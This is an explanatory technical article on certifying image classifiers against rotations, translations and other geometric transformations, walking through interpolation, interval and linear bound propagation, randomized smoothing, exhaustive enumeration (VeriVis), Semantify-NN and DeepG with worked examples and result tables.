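# Certified robustness of image classifiers to rotations, translations and other geometric transformations

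## What it means to certify a classifier against rotations and shifts

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that computes a score for each class in a fixed list and returns the class with the highest score. A useful classifier should give the same answer for pictures of the same object at different angles, positions and sizes, but trained networks often do not. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) includes a picture of a milk can that a standard model labels a cocktail shaker after the picture is rotated.

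The obvious check is to rotate a test image by many angles and run the classifier on each result. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, did this for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all of them correctly. By that measure, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The angles that fooled a network on a given image were scattered over the range, with correct answers in between.

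Testing a classifier at selected angles can miss failures scattered between them. If 31 evenly spaced angles cover a 60-degree range, they are two degrees apart, and an image classified correctly at 4 and 6 degrees may be misclassified at 5. A finer grid narrows the gaps but can't eliminate them. Certification instead proves that the classification holds at every angle in the range.

### How a computer rotates an image

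Such a proof must start from what the computer does to the pixels. A digital image is a grid of brightness values, here between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three such grids, all treated in the same way. The *transformation parameter*, written κ, is the number or numbers that specify the transformation, such as one angle for a rotation or two distances for a shift.

To find the brightness at position (x, y) in the new image, the computer works backwards. It applies the inverse transformation to (x, y) and so finds the point of the original image that lands there. This point rarely coincides with a pixel, so the computer estimates the brightness from the pixels around it. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the two steps as

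p_κ(x, y) = I( T_κ⁻¹(x, y) )

where T_κ⁻¹ is the inverse transformation and I the interpolation. With coordinates measured from the centre of the image, the inverse maps are:

| Transformation | Parameter | Point in the original image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | angle θ | (x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Translation (shift) | distances v₁, v₂ | (x − v₁, y − v₂) |
| Scaling | factor λ | (x/λ, y/λ) |
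| Shear | factor m | (x − m·y, y) |

The usual interpolation is bilinear, a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more:

I(x, y) = Σₖ Σₗ p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |x − k|) · max(0, 1 − |y − l|)

The sums run over all pixels (k, l) of the original. A pixel at least one step away horizontally or vertically gets weight zero, so at most four pixels contribute.

For example, when an image is rotated by 30 degrees, the inverse map sends the pixel (2, 1) to x = 2 × 0.866 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.232 and y = −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.866 = −0.134. This point lies between columns 2 and 3 and between rows −1 and 0. Suppose the original image has brightness 0.9 at (2, 0), 0.1 at (3, 0), 0.5 at (2, −1) and 0 at (3, −1). The interpolation formula gives these pixels the weights 0.665, 0.201, 0.103 and 0.031, so the new brightness is 0.599 + 0.020 + 0.051 + 0, or about 0.67.

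### The statement to prove

Write X for the original image, X_κ for the image after a transformation with parameter κ, fᵢ for the score of class i, and c for the class the network predicts on X. For a range K of parameters, say all angles from −10 to 10 degrees, the goal is to prove

f_c(X_κ) > fᵢ(X_κ) for every class i ≠ c and every κ in K.

A *certificate* is a proof of this statement, either absolute or at a stated level of confidence. A method is *sound* if it never certifies a range that contains a parameter at which the class changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, defines a *verifier* as a program that either proves a property or returns "unknown", and calls a verifier *complete* if it produces a counterexample whenever the property is false. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU neuron,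 which appears below, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely quickly with the size of the network. Verifiers for networks of practical size are therefore sound but incomplete, and they sometimes return "unknown" for images on which the classifier is stable.

A certificate establishes stability. If the network is wrong about the original image, the certificate proves that it stays wrong over the whole range. Researchers therefore report two numbers together. *Clean accuracy* is the share of untransformed test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the method also certifies over the stated range, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. (Some papers divide by the correctly classified images only, which gives higher figures.)

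### Why so few parameters are still hard

A rotation has one parameter and a rotation combined with a shift has three, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values. The geometric problem therefore looks simpler, because it is easy to lay a grid over three dimensions but impossible to search 3,072 exhaustively.

The way pixel values depend on the transformation parameter makes certification difficult, and every pixel in an image has its own curve. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), Balunović, Baader and colleagues follow one pixel of an MNIST digit through a rotation. At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, its brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The brightness barely changes between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, a rotation of about six degrees, and then drops steeply.

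The curves also have kinks. In the worked example above, the source point crosses row 0 at an angle of about 26.6 degrees. Above that angle row −1 contributes to the average, below it row 1 does, and the slope jumps as one row replaces the other. For a sampling point that moves t pixels along one axis, with |t| < 1, Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, give the change in brightness exactly:

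t · (b − a)/2 + |t| · (a − 2p + b)/2

Here p is the brightness of the pixel, and a and b are the brightnesses of its neighbours on the negative and positive sides. With a = 0.2, p = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the brightness falls by 0.5 per pixel in one direction and 0.7 in the other. This kink is at t = 0, the untransformed image, so even the smallest rotations and shifts start from a point with no single slope. The effects of separate transformations do not simply add up there either. In a search on CIFAR-10, Bounja and Sakat found 51 changes of class when they chose transformations using the joint response to rotation and shift, and 41 when they used the separate axes.

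Gradient methods, which follow the slope of the network's error uphill, work poorly on this error landscape. On CIFAR-10, the standard network tested by Engstrom and colleagues had an apparent accuracy of 63% under a gradient search, but only 3% under a plain grid search. Because gradient search misses so many known failures, its failure to find any cannot guarantee that none exist.

Existing certificates for pixel noise do not work for rotations and shifts either. They cover all images within a small distance of the original, measured as either the largest change in any one pixel or the length of the whole change read as a single vector (the ℓ₂ norm). A shift by one pixel moves every edge, and a pixel on a sharp edge can go from black to white. For a four-layer MNIST network, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation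 Functions*, could rule out a switch to a randomly chosen other class only if no pixel changed by more than about 0.01, a limit averaged over 100 test images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, report ImageNet results for vector lengths from 0.5 to 3. A shift that changes 1,000 brightness values by 80 levels out of 255 has a length of about 10. Enlarging the region to include the rotated image does not help, because a region that large also contains pictures of other things, and a useful classifier should not give them all the same answer.

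Training against pixel noise does not reliably protect a classifier against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that a network trained this way had 1% accuracy under their grid of rotations and shifts, compared with 26% for an ordinary network.

### Bounding the output of a network

Verifiers for this problem mostly use *bound propagation*. The verifier starts with a set of images that contains every X_κ, then computes bounds on each neuron from the bounds on the previous layer until it reaches the class scores.

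The simplest version uses *interval bounds*, a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. This is fast, but it ignores how quantities vary together. Suppose two pixels always have the same brightness t as the angle changes, with t between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes their difference. The difference is always 0, but the computed interval is −1 to 1. This excess width compounds over many layers until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

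A *linear relaxation* keeps more of the information. It encloses each quantity between two linear functions of the inputs, so that in the example the two t's cancel. Weighted sums pass through exactly. The difficulty lies in the nonlinear step after each sum, most often the ReLU, which returns y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues, whose method has the name CROWN, treat it as follows. Let l and u be the lowest and highest possible values of y. If l ≥ 0 the output is simply y, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0. If l < 0 < u, they use the lines

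upper: u/(u − l) · (y − l)  lower: a · y, with a between 0 and 1

and set a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For l = −1 and u = 3 the upper line is 0.75(y + 1) and the lower line is y. At y = 3 the two meet at the true value, 3. At y = 0 they leave a gap from 0 to 0.75. An interval would allow anything from 0 to 3 in both cases.

The verifier then works back through the layers from the margin f_c − fᵢ. At each ReLU it substitutes the lower or upper line, depending on the sign of the weight in front, so that the result is a lower bound on the true margin. This leaves a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum is easy to compute. If the pixels in turn have linear bounds in the angle, one more substitution gives a linear function of the angle alone, whose minimum lies at an end of the range. If the minimum is positive for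 every rival class i, the prediction is certified for the whole range.

CROWN handled networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced a closely related verifier, DeepPoly, and used it to give the first proofs of robustness to rotations with linear interpolation. Both kinds of bound tighten as the range narrows, so verifiers usually cut the range into *sub-intervals*, perhaps one degree wide, and certify the whole range only if every sub-interval passes.

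### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation needs access to every weight and slows down as networks grow, whereas randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It builds a *smoothed classifier* g from an ordinary network f, the *base classifier*. For an image X, g returns the class that f is most likely to return when random Gaussian noise is added to every pixel.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far such an answer reaches. If f returns the top class A with probability at least p_A, and returns any other class with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every image that differs from X by a vector of length less than

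R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, it rises to 1.16.

The argument is simplest with two classes. Moving the image by a vector δ moves all its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that return A with probability p_A on the original noisy copies, the probability of A falls most for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier does at least as well. Because this worst-case classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius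 from the two class probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A, set so that the certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Sampling also limits the radius. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, R is only about 3.8σ. No other certified method worked on ImageNet at the time. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, with a clean accuracy of 67%.

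The natural way to apply randomized smoothing to rotations is to add noise to the angle instead of the pixels. But the proof requires that rotating an image by one angle and then another gives the same result as rotating it once by their sum. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* that this does not hold for rotations with interpolation.

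### Certified, refuted and undecided

Bound propagation gives a *deterministic certificate* about the network itself, which is certain to hold unless the implementation has a bug. Smoothing gives a *probabilistic certificate* about the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee must use that classifier instead of the original network. At an error rate of 0.001 per image, one should expect up to ten false certificates in 10,000.

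With either tool, a missing certificate is not evidence that the classifier fails. Showing failure requires finding a parameter at which the predicted class changes. Balunović and colleagues tested an MNIST network with both random transformations and a verifier, under scaling of up to 5%, rotation of up to 5 degrees and slight changes of contrast and brightness. A hundred random transformations per image never caused a misclassification, yet the verifier certified only 34% of the correctly classified images. The remaining 66% are undecided. Some may be misclassified at a parameter that the random trials missed, and on others the network may be stable but the bounds too loose to prove it. For a network with standard training and shifts of up to two pixels, random trials found misclassifications for 52% of the images and the verifier certified 12%, so the share that is robust lies between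 12% and 48%.

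## 2017 to 2020: checking every shift, and bounding each pixel separately

A continuous range of rotation angles can produce finitely or infinitely many images, depending on how the program handles a source point that falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation blends the neighbouring pixels, so almost any change of angle changes the image. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, so the image changes only when a source point moves closer to a different pixel.

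In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues used this fact to verify classifiers. Their tool, VeriVis, lists every distinct image that a range of parameters can produce and runs the classifier on each one, so it doesn't have to compute any bounds.

### Testing every distinct image

To make the list, VeriVis needs the parameter values at which the image changes, which Pei and colleagues call critical. Shifts are easy, because every shift rounds to a whole number of pixels. Under rotation, each pixel travels on a circle around the centre of the image, and its rounded position changes when the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. If a pixel that starts at (i, j) crosses such a line at (i′, j′), the critical angle is

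θ = arccos( (i·i′ + j·j′) / (√(i² + j²) · √(i′² + j′²)) )

For example, the pixel (2, 1) lies 2.236 pixel widths from the centre. As it rotates anticlockwise, it crosses the line y = 1.5 at (1.658, 1.5), after 15.6 degrees, and the line x = 1.5 at (1.5, 1.658), after 21.3 degrees. Its rounded position is (2, 1) up to 15.6 degrees, (2, 2) between 15.6 and 21.3 degrees, and then (1, 2). VeriVis computes these angles for all pixels and sorts them into one list. No pixel's rounded position changes between two neighbouring angles on the list, so a single test covers every rotation between them.

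The list gets long for large images. Pei and colleagues show that an image with n pixels has at most on the order of n² critical angles, since each pixel can land in at most n places. Their own counts grow more slowly. For rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, they give maximums of 8,370 angles for an image 100 pixels square, 95,496 for 224 pixels and 225,552 for 299 pixels. This growth is close to the cube of the side length, or n^1.5, as expected, since the number of grid lines a circle crosses is proportional to its radius. Doubling the side length therefore requires about eight times as many tests. Shears of up to 0.01 in each direction need up to 810,000 tests at 299 pixels, while shifts of up to ten pixels need 400 at any image size.

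Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer cars, with ten images for each transformation. Rotations of at most 2 degrees changed the answers of all six ImageNet classifiers. The average share of a photograph's possible rotated images that caused failures ranged from about 5% for Xception to 27% for VGG-19. With shifts of up to ten pixels, the classifiers failed on between 19 and 197 of the 400 shifted images. The commercial services were slow and charged for each query, so Pei and colleagues did not test rotations on them.

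They give a verified figure for how often a classifier passes for only one geometric transformation, mirror reflection, which has just three variants. The network MobileNet kept its answer under all three for 33% of 100,000 ImageNet test images.

Exhaustive testing needs no access to the network's weights, and it is complete, since every run ends in either a proof or a counterexample. A larger network makes each test slower but does not add tests. On a laptop with a graphics processor, checking VGG-19 on one photograph took about 9 seconds for shifts, 12 minutes for rotations and 31 minutes for shears. The method becomes slow for combinations of transformations, because VeriVis pairs every critical value of one with every critical value of the other. Rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with shifts of up to ten pixels would give 38 million images for one photograph, which would take more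 than two and a half days to check at VeriVis's speed on VGG-19.

Enumeration remains the obvious choice when the only transformations are whole-pixel shifts. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) used it on small networks and certified shifts averaging 4.1 to 5.5 pixels on MNIST and 2.8 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Each run took about a second.

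The method does not work with bilinear interpolation, because the blend of neighbouring pixels changes continuously as a source point moves, so the image no longer stays the same between critical angles. If the program rounds brightness to the usual 256 levels, the number of images is finite again, but far larger than before. A pixel on a sharp edge passes through dozens of levels where nearest-neighbour interpolation makes one jump, and thousands of pixels do this at different angles.

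### Interval bounds on a rotated pixel

Singh and colleagues replaced the list of images with interval bounds on the brightness of each pixel. Their method runs through the rotation procedure step by step with an interval in place of each number. The range of angles gives intervals for the sine and cosine, these give intervals for the coordinates of the source point, and the coordinates give intervals for the interpolation weights and then the brightness. The resulting box is the set of all images in which every pixel lies within its own interval. It contains every rotated image, so if the verifier DeepPoly proves the class for the whole box, it has proved it for the whole range of angles. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers of its kind.

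Interval arithmetic can loosen the bounds as early as the coordinate calculation. For the pixel (2, 1), the horizontal coordinate of the source point is 2 cos θ + sin θ. As θ increases from 20 to 30 degrees, the cosine falls from 0.940 to 0.866 and the sine rises from 0.342 to 0.5. The two changes nearly cancel, so the true coordinate stays between 2.221 and 2.236. Interval arithmetic adds the smallest values of the two terms for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound, even though they occur at different angles. This gives a range of 2.074 to 2.379, which is about twenty times too wide.

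The same thing happens in the interpolation. Suppose a source point lies between a pixel of brightness 0.2 and one of brightness 0.8, at a distance d from the darker pixel, where d can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The new brightness is

(1 − d) · 0.2 + d · 0.8 = 0.2 + 0.6d

which ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the two products separately. The first lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0 and 0.4, so the sum lies between 0.1 and 0.6. To get 0.1, d would have to be 0.5 in the first product and 0 in the second.

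Singh and colleagues reduce this error in two ways. First, a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the values it averages, here 0.2 to 0.8, so they keep only the part of the interval inside that range. In the example, this shrinks the interval from [0.1, 0.6] to [0.2, 0.6]. Second, they split the range of transformations into slices, bound the brightness on each slice, and take the smallest interval that covers all the results. With two slices, slicing alone shrinks the original interval to [0.15, 0.55]. With m slices the excess width is 0.2/m, so 300 slices remove nearly all of it.

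Even perfect intervals for each pixel also lose the information that all pixels change together as the angle changes. The images that a rotation produces form a single curve in the space of all images, while the box around them has as many dimensions as there are pixels, and nearly all the images in it cannot be produced by any rotation. Cutting the range of angles into thinner slices does not help if the method merges them into one box. The only remedy is to give the verifier a narrower range of angles each time.

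The experiment by Singh and colleagues shows both effects. They took one MNIST image of a 3 and a network with 610 hidden neurons, and set out to prove that the network recognizes the digit at every angle from −45 to 65 degrees. They also allowed a change of up to 0.001 in each pixel before the rotation. They made four attempts:

| Sub-intervals | Slices in each | Time for pixel bounds | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
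|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The proof needs both slices and sub-intervals, which takes 66,000 interval calculations and 220 runs of the verifier. A single box around 110 degrees of rotation is far too large, even when 10,000 slices make the interval for each pixel nearly exact. Splitting the range into 220 sub-intervals of half a degree makes the boxes small enough, but without slices some of the pixel intervals are still too wide.

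This result covers a single image on a small network, so it shows that such proofs are possible but gives little evidence of how often they succeed. Balunović and colleagues later compared interval bounds with linear bounds on MNIST. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 7% of correctly classified images with interval bounds and 88% with linear bounds. Interval bounds remained useful for their speed, especially on graphics processors and during training.

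Singh and colleagues also use an interpolation rule that differs slightly from bilinear interpolation. They weight each pixel by 1 minus its straight-line distance from the source point, with a minimum of zero, and then divide by the sum of the weights. For the 30-degree example in the previous section, this gives a brightness of 0.69, where bilinear interpolation gives 0.67. A certificate covers only the interpolation rule used to compute it, so strictly speaking theirs does not carry over to a program that rotates images bilinearly. DeepPoly does guard against rounding errors in its arithmetic. It always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can't produce a false proof.

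### Rotation as extra layers of the network

Mohapatra and colleagues tried to account for how the pixels change together. Their framework, Semantify-NN, represents the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier. The combined network takes the transformation parameter as its input, and the original image becomes part of its fixed weights. A verifier built for pixel noise can then work on an input with one or two dimensions instead of hundreds.

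A change of contrast c and brightness b shows the idea at its simplest. It turns a pixel value x into (1 + c)·x + b, cut off at 0 and 1. This equals

ReLU((1 + c)·x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)·x + b − 1)

so one additional ReLU layer does the whole job.

Rotation needs a less ordinary layer. Mohapatra and colleagues use the same distance-based weights as Singh and colleagues. The brightness of a new pixel is

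x′ = Σₖ xₖ · mₖ(θ),  with mₖ(θ) = max(0, 1 − rₖ(θ)) / Σₗ max(0, 1 − rₗ(θ))

where xₖ is the brightness of the original pixel k and rₖ(θ) is its distance from the source point at angle θ. The functions mₖ play the role that the ReLU plays elsewhere in the network, and the sum over k is an ordinary weighted sum with the original brightnesses as weights. A verifier such as CROWN only needs an upper and a lower line for each mₖ over the range of angles. The pixel bounds that come out are linear functions of the angle, not fixed numbers, so the verifier can in principle take account of the fact that all pixels share one angle.

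In practice, no pair of straight lines encloses mₖ closely. As the angle changes, the source point passes close to a given pixel only briefly, so mₖ is zero over most of the range and has a narrow spike that can reach 1.

Worse, the errors add up across pixels. Consider a patch of uniform grey with brightness 0.5, and a source point whose position d moves along a row from pixel 0 to pixel 2, with bilinear weights for simplicity. The true weights always sum to 1, so the brightness stays at 0.5. At d = 1, the weight of pixel 1 peaks at 1, so its upper line must be at least 1 there. The weights of pixels 0 and 2 are both zero at that point, but straight lines that lie above them over the whole range have a height of at least 0.5. The upper bounds on the weights therefore sum to at least 2, which makes the upper bound on the brightness at least 1. The lower lines all have a height of at most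 0 at d = 1, so the lower bound on the brightness is at most 0. The bounds therefore allow any brightness from black to white, even though the patch does not change.

The range would still need to be split even with better lines. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if a verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, using a single set of linear relaxations, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. This is because every step of such a verifier uses only linear inequalities, and a linear inequality that holds for two images also holds for any blend of them. Blends of rotated images can look like something else. Mohapatra and colleagues show two versions of a 3 whose average looks like an 8. A good classifier should call the blend an 8, so no verifier of this type can certify both versions in one pass. The theorem also applies to DeepPoly, so the single box around 110 degrees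 of rotation was bound to fail if the network classified any blend of the rotated 3s as another digit.

Splitting the range into separate runs multiplies the computing time by the number of pieces, and Mohapatra and colleagues estimated that rotations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would need about 40,000 pieces. They therefore combined this splitting with a faster method, which they call implicit splitting. The verifier cuts each sub-interval into slices and computes the range of each neuron on every slice. It then merges these ranges to build one linear relaxation, so the part that takes the most computation runs once per sub-interval instead of once per slice. Singh and colleagues used their 300 slices in a similar way, but only for the pixels, while implicit splitting continues through the layers of the classifier.

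The next table gives the average angle, in degrees, that Mohapatra and colleagues certified on several networks. The last column gives the average angle at which a grid search found a failure, so it is an upper limit for any certificate.

| Network | One pass, no slices | One pass, 10 slices | Half-degree sub-intervals, 100 slices each | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.63 | 2.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 |
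| MNIST, convolutional | 0.17 | 0.65 | 43.3 | 48.0 |
| Traffic signs, 4 layers | 0.04 | 0.21 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.006 | 0.03 | 14.8 | 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.04 | 10.7 | 30.8 |

The method certifies almost nothing without splitting. With splitting, the certified angles for digits and traffic signs come close to the upper limit. On CIFAR-10 they reach less than half of that limit, which leaves a wide range of angles undecided.

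The angles also look better than they would under the definition in the previous section, which requires a certificate to rule out every rival class. Mohapatra and colleagues checked each of 200 test images against only one rival, chosen at random. An average angle can't be compared directly with a certified accuracy either, because it doesn't give the share of images that are safe over a given range.

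A smaller test on ten MNIST images shows how the two kinds of splitting work together. With half-degree sub-intervals, Mohapatra and colleagues certified nothing without slices, an average of 40 degrees with five slices, and 50 degrees with eight. With 2-degree sub-intervals, the average reached 40 degrees with 15 slices and did not improve with 20. They suggest that their theorem explains this, because slices tighten the bounds within a pass but each pass must still certify every blend of the images it covers.

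## 2019: DeepG and linear bounds on transformed pixels

Singh et al. and Mohapatra et al. bounded the parts of the rotation procedure separately and then combined the results, so errors in one part carried over into the next. In 2019, Balunović et al. introduced DeepG, which treats the whole calculation, from the transformation parameter to the final brightness of a pixel, as one function and encloses it between two straight lines.

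For example, suppose a diagonal shift moves the source point t pixel widths right and t up, from a black pixel towards a white one diagonally next to it, and the other two neighbours are also black. The white pixel's bilinear weight is t × t, so the brightness is t², which averages 0.33 as t goes from 0 to 1. The best straight line below this curve is t − 0.25, which touches it at t = 0.5 and averages 0.25.

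A step-by-step method first bounds the two factors, then needs a lower bound for the product a·b that holds for any a and b between 0 and 1. The best linear choices are 0 and a + b − 1. Here a and b both equal t, so the second is 2t − 1. Both bounds average 0 over the range, so the average gap below the curve is four times as large as with the line t − 0.25. The gap is larger because the method doesn't use the fact that a and b are equal.

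### The best line for one pixel

Let p_κ be the brightness of one pixel after a transformation with parameter κ, and let h be the range of parameters under study. DeepG looks for a lower line with slope w and height b such that

w · κ + b ≤ p_κ for every κ in h

and, among all such lines, for one that minimizes the average gap

L(w, b) = (1/V) ∫ₕ ( p_κ − (w · κ + b) ) dκ

where V is the volume of h (for a single angle, the width of the range). The upper line minimizes the average gap on the other side. With several parameters, h is a box, w holds one slope for each parameter, and the lines become planes. Interval bounds are the special case in which every slope is zero.

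The formula is the same for any combination of rotation, shift, scaling and shear, because it depends only on the final brightness. Changes in contrast and brightness add two more parameters. In a step-by-step method, each extra transformation can loosen the bounds further.

Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the condition must hold at infinitely many parameters and the integral has no convenient formula. DeepG first finds a line that satisfies the condition at a sample of parameters, then bounds how far it can violate the condition at any other parameter, and shifts the line by that bound.

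### Step 1: fit a line to samples

DeepG draws N parameters κ₁, …, κ_N at random from h and computes the pixel's brightness at each. It then finds the line that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ ( p_κᵢ − (w · κᵢ + b) )

while staying at or below every sampled brightness. This is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly.

Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of an MNIST digit, at position (5, 1), for rotations from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). They number rows and columns with odd integers from the centre, so this pixel is in the third column to the right of the centre and the first row above it. With five sampled angles φ, the linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ:

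| Angle (radians) | Brightness | Line from step 1 | Line after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The average gap equals the average sampled brightness, 0.82, minus the line's height at the average sampled angle, 0.38, so the program picks the line that is highest at 0.38 while staying below all five points. That line touches the samples at angles 0.1 and 0.7 and passes below the other three.

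This line is not yet a valid bound. At angle 0 its height is 1.07, which is at least 0.07 too high because no pixel can be brighter than 1.

### Step 2: bound the worst violation

The violation at κ is the amount by which the line lies above the true brightness:

f(κ) = w · κ + b − p_κ

DeepG needs an upper limit on f over the whole of h. It gets one from a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast f can change. If dᵢ is the width of the box in direction i, and the slope of f in that direction never exceeds Gᵢ in either sign, then everywhere in the box

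f(κ) ≤ f(centre) + ½ Σᵢ Gᵢ dᵢ

because no point is further than dᵢ/2 from the centre in direction i.

For a wide box, this limit is far too high. Suppose the slope of f in the example never exceeds 2 per radian. At the middle of the range, 0.39 radians, the line is about 0.20 below the brightness, so f is −0.20 and the limit is −0.20 + 2 × 0.39 = 0.58. Halving the range lowers the limit to about 0.3 in each half, and further cuts lower it more.

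DeepG organizes these cuts by branch-and-bound, a standard optimization technique. It keeps the boxes in a queue sorted by their limits, splits the box with the highest limit, and computes new limits for the pieces. It also records the largest value of f found at the centre of any box. The search stops once no limit exceeds that value by more than a chosen tolerance ε. It can therefore skip most of the range and focus on the parts where the line might be worst.

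To find the slope limits Gᵢ, DeepG runs the derivative calculation with intervals in place of numbers. These limits can be loose, like the interval bounds on pixels, but here looseness only slows the search, which keeps cutting until it reaches the tolerance. DeepG also uses the signs of the slopes. Where the brightness in the example falls by less than 0.9 per radian, f can only decrease as the angle grows, so one evaluation at the left end of that stretch gives its maximum there. With several parameters, DeepG chooses the direction of each cut by multiplying the width of the box by the slope limit. Balunović and colleagues found that these refinements made the search converge faster than the textbook version.

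Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, prove that this step is valid even though the brightness curve has kinks, where its slope is undefined. The brightness is continuous and has a slope everywhere except on the boundaries between interpolation cells, the squares formed by four neighbouring pixels, so the largest slope inside the cells is a valid limit for the whole range. A program can bound the slope in each cell that the source point might enter and take the extremes of those bounds.

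### Step 3: move the line

If the search returns a violation v with tolerance ε, the true maximum is at most v + ε, and DeepG lowers the line by that amount. For pixel (5, 1), with ε = 0.02, the search finds v = 0.08. The sound lower line is therefore

1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.9φ = 0.97 − 0.9φ

The upper line goes through the same steps with the signs reversed.

Even for this one pixel, the sloping line gives a tighter lower bound on average than an interval does. The brightness is 0.44 at 0.7 radians, so an interval's lower bound can be at most 0.44 at every angle. The sloping line starts at 0.97 and averages 0.62 over the range.

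The fit is still loose in the middle, where the brightness stays high before it drops. A reviewer for the NeurIPS 2019 conference remarked that one more cut, at π/8, would greatly reduce the enclosed area. The five samples support this. Before any shift, the largest gap between the samples and the line is 0.21, at an angle of 0.4. With separate lines for the samples on each side of π/8, it falls to 0.03.

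### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Balunović and colleagues prove that their lines are asymptotically optimal. Let (w*, b*) be the best possible lower line and (w, b) the one that DeepG computes from N samples with tolerance ε. For every δ > 0 there is a number N_δ such that, whenever N > N_δ,

| L(w, b) − L(w*, b*) | < δ + ε with high probability.

With enough samples, the average gap exceeds its smallest possible value by at most the tolerance plus an arbitrarily small amount. A longer search can make the tolerance arbitrarily small too.

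The phrase "with high probability" applies only to how tight the line is. Steps 2 and 3 correct any line, including one from a bad sample, so the certificate is deterministic. A bad sample loosens the bounds and can cause the verifier to fail, but it cannot produce a false proof.

The theorem gives no value for N_δ, so a user can't tell from it how many samples are enough. Even the best line may fit poorly, because a straight line can't closely follow a sharply bending curve, however many samples are used. A small average gap is also only a proxy for the goal of a positive margin between the class scores. DeepG treats every pixel alike, even though the same gap can ruin the proof in an important pixel and do no damage in one that hardly affects the scores.

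In practice, few samples suffice. Balunović and colleagues tried four settings on rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%:

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between the lines | Certified | Time for pixel bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

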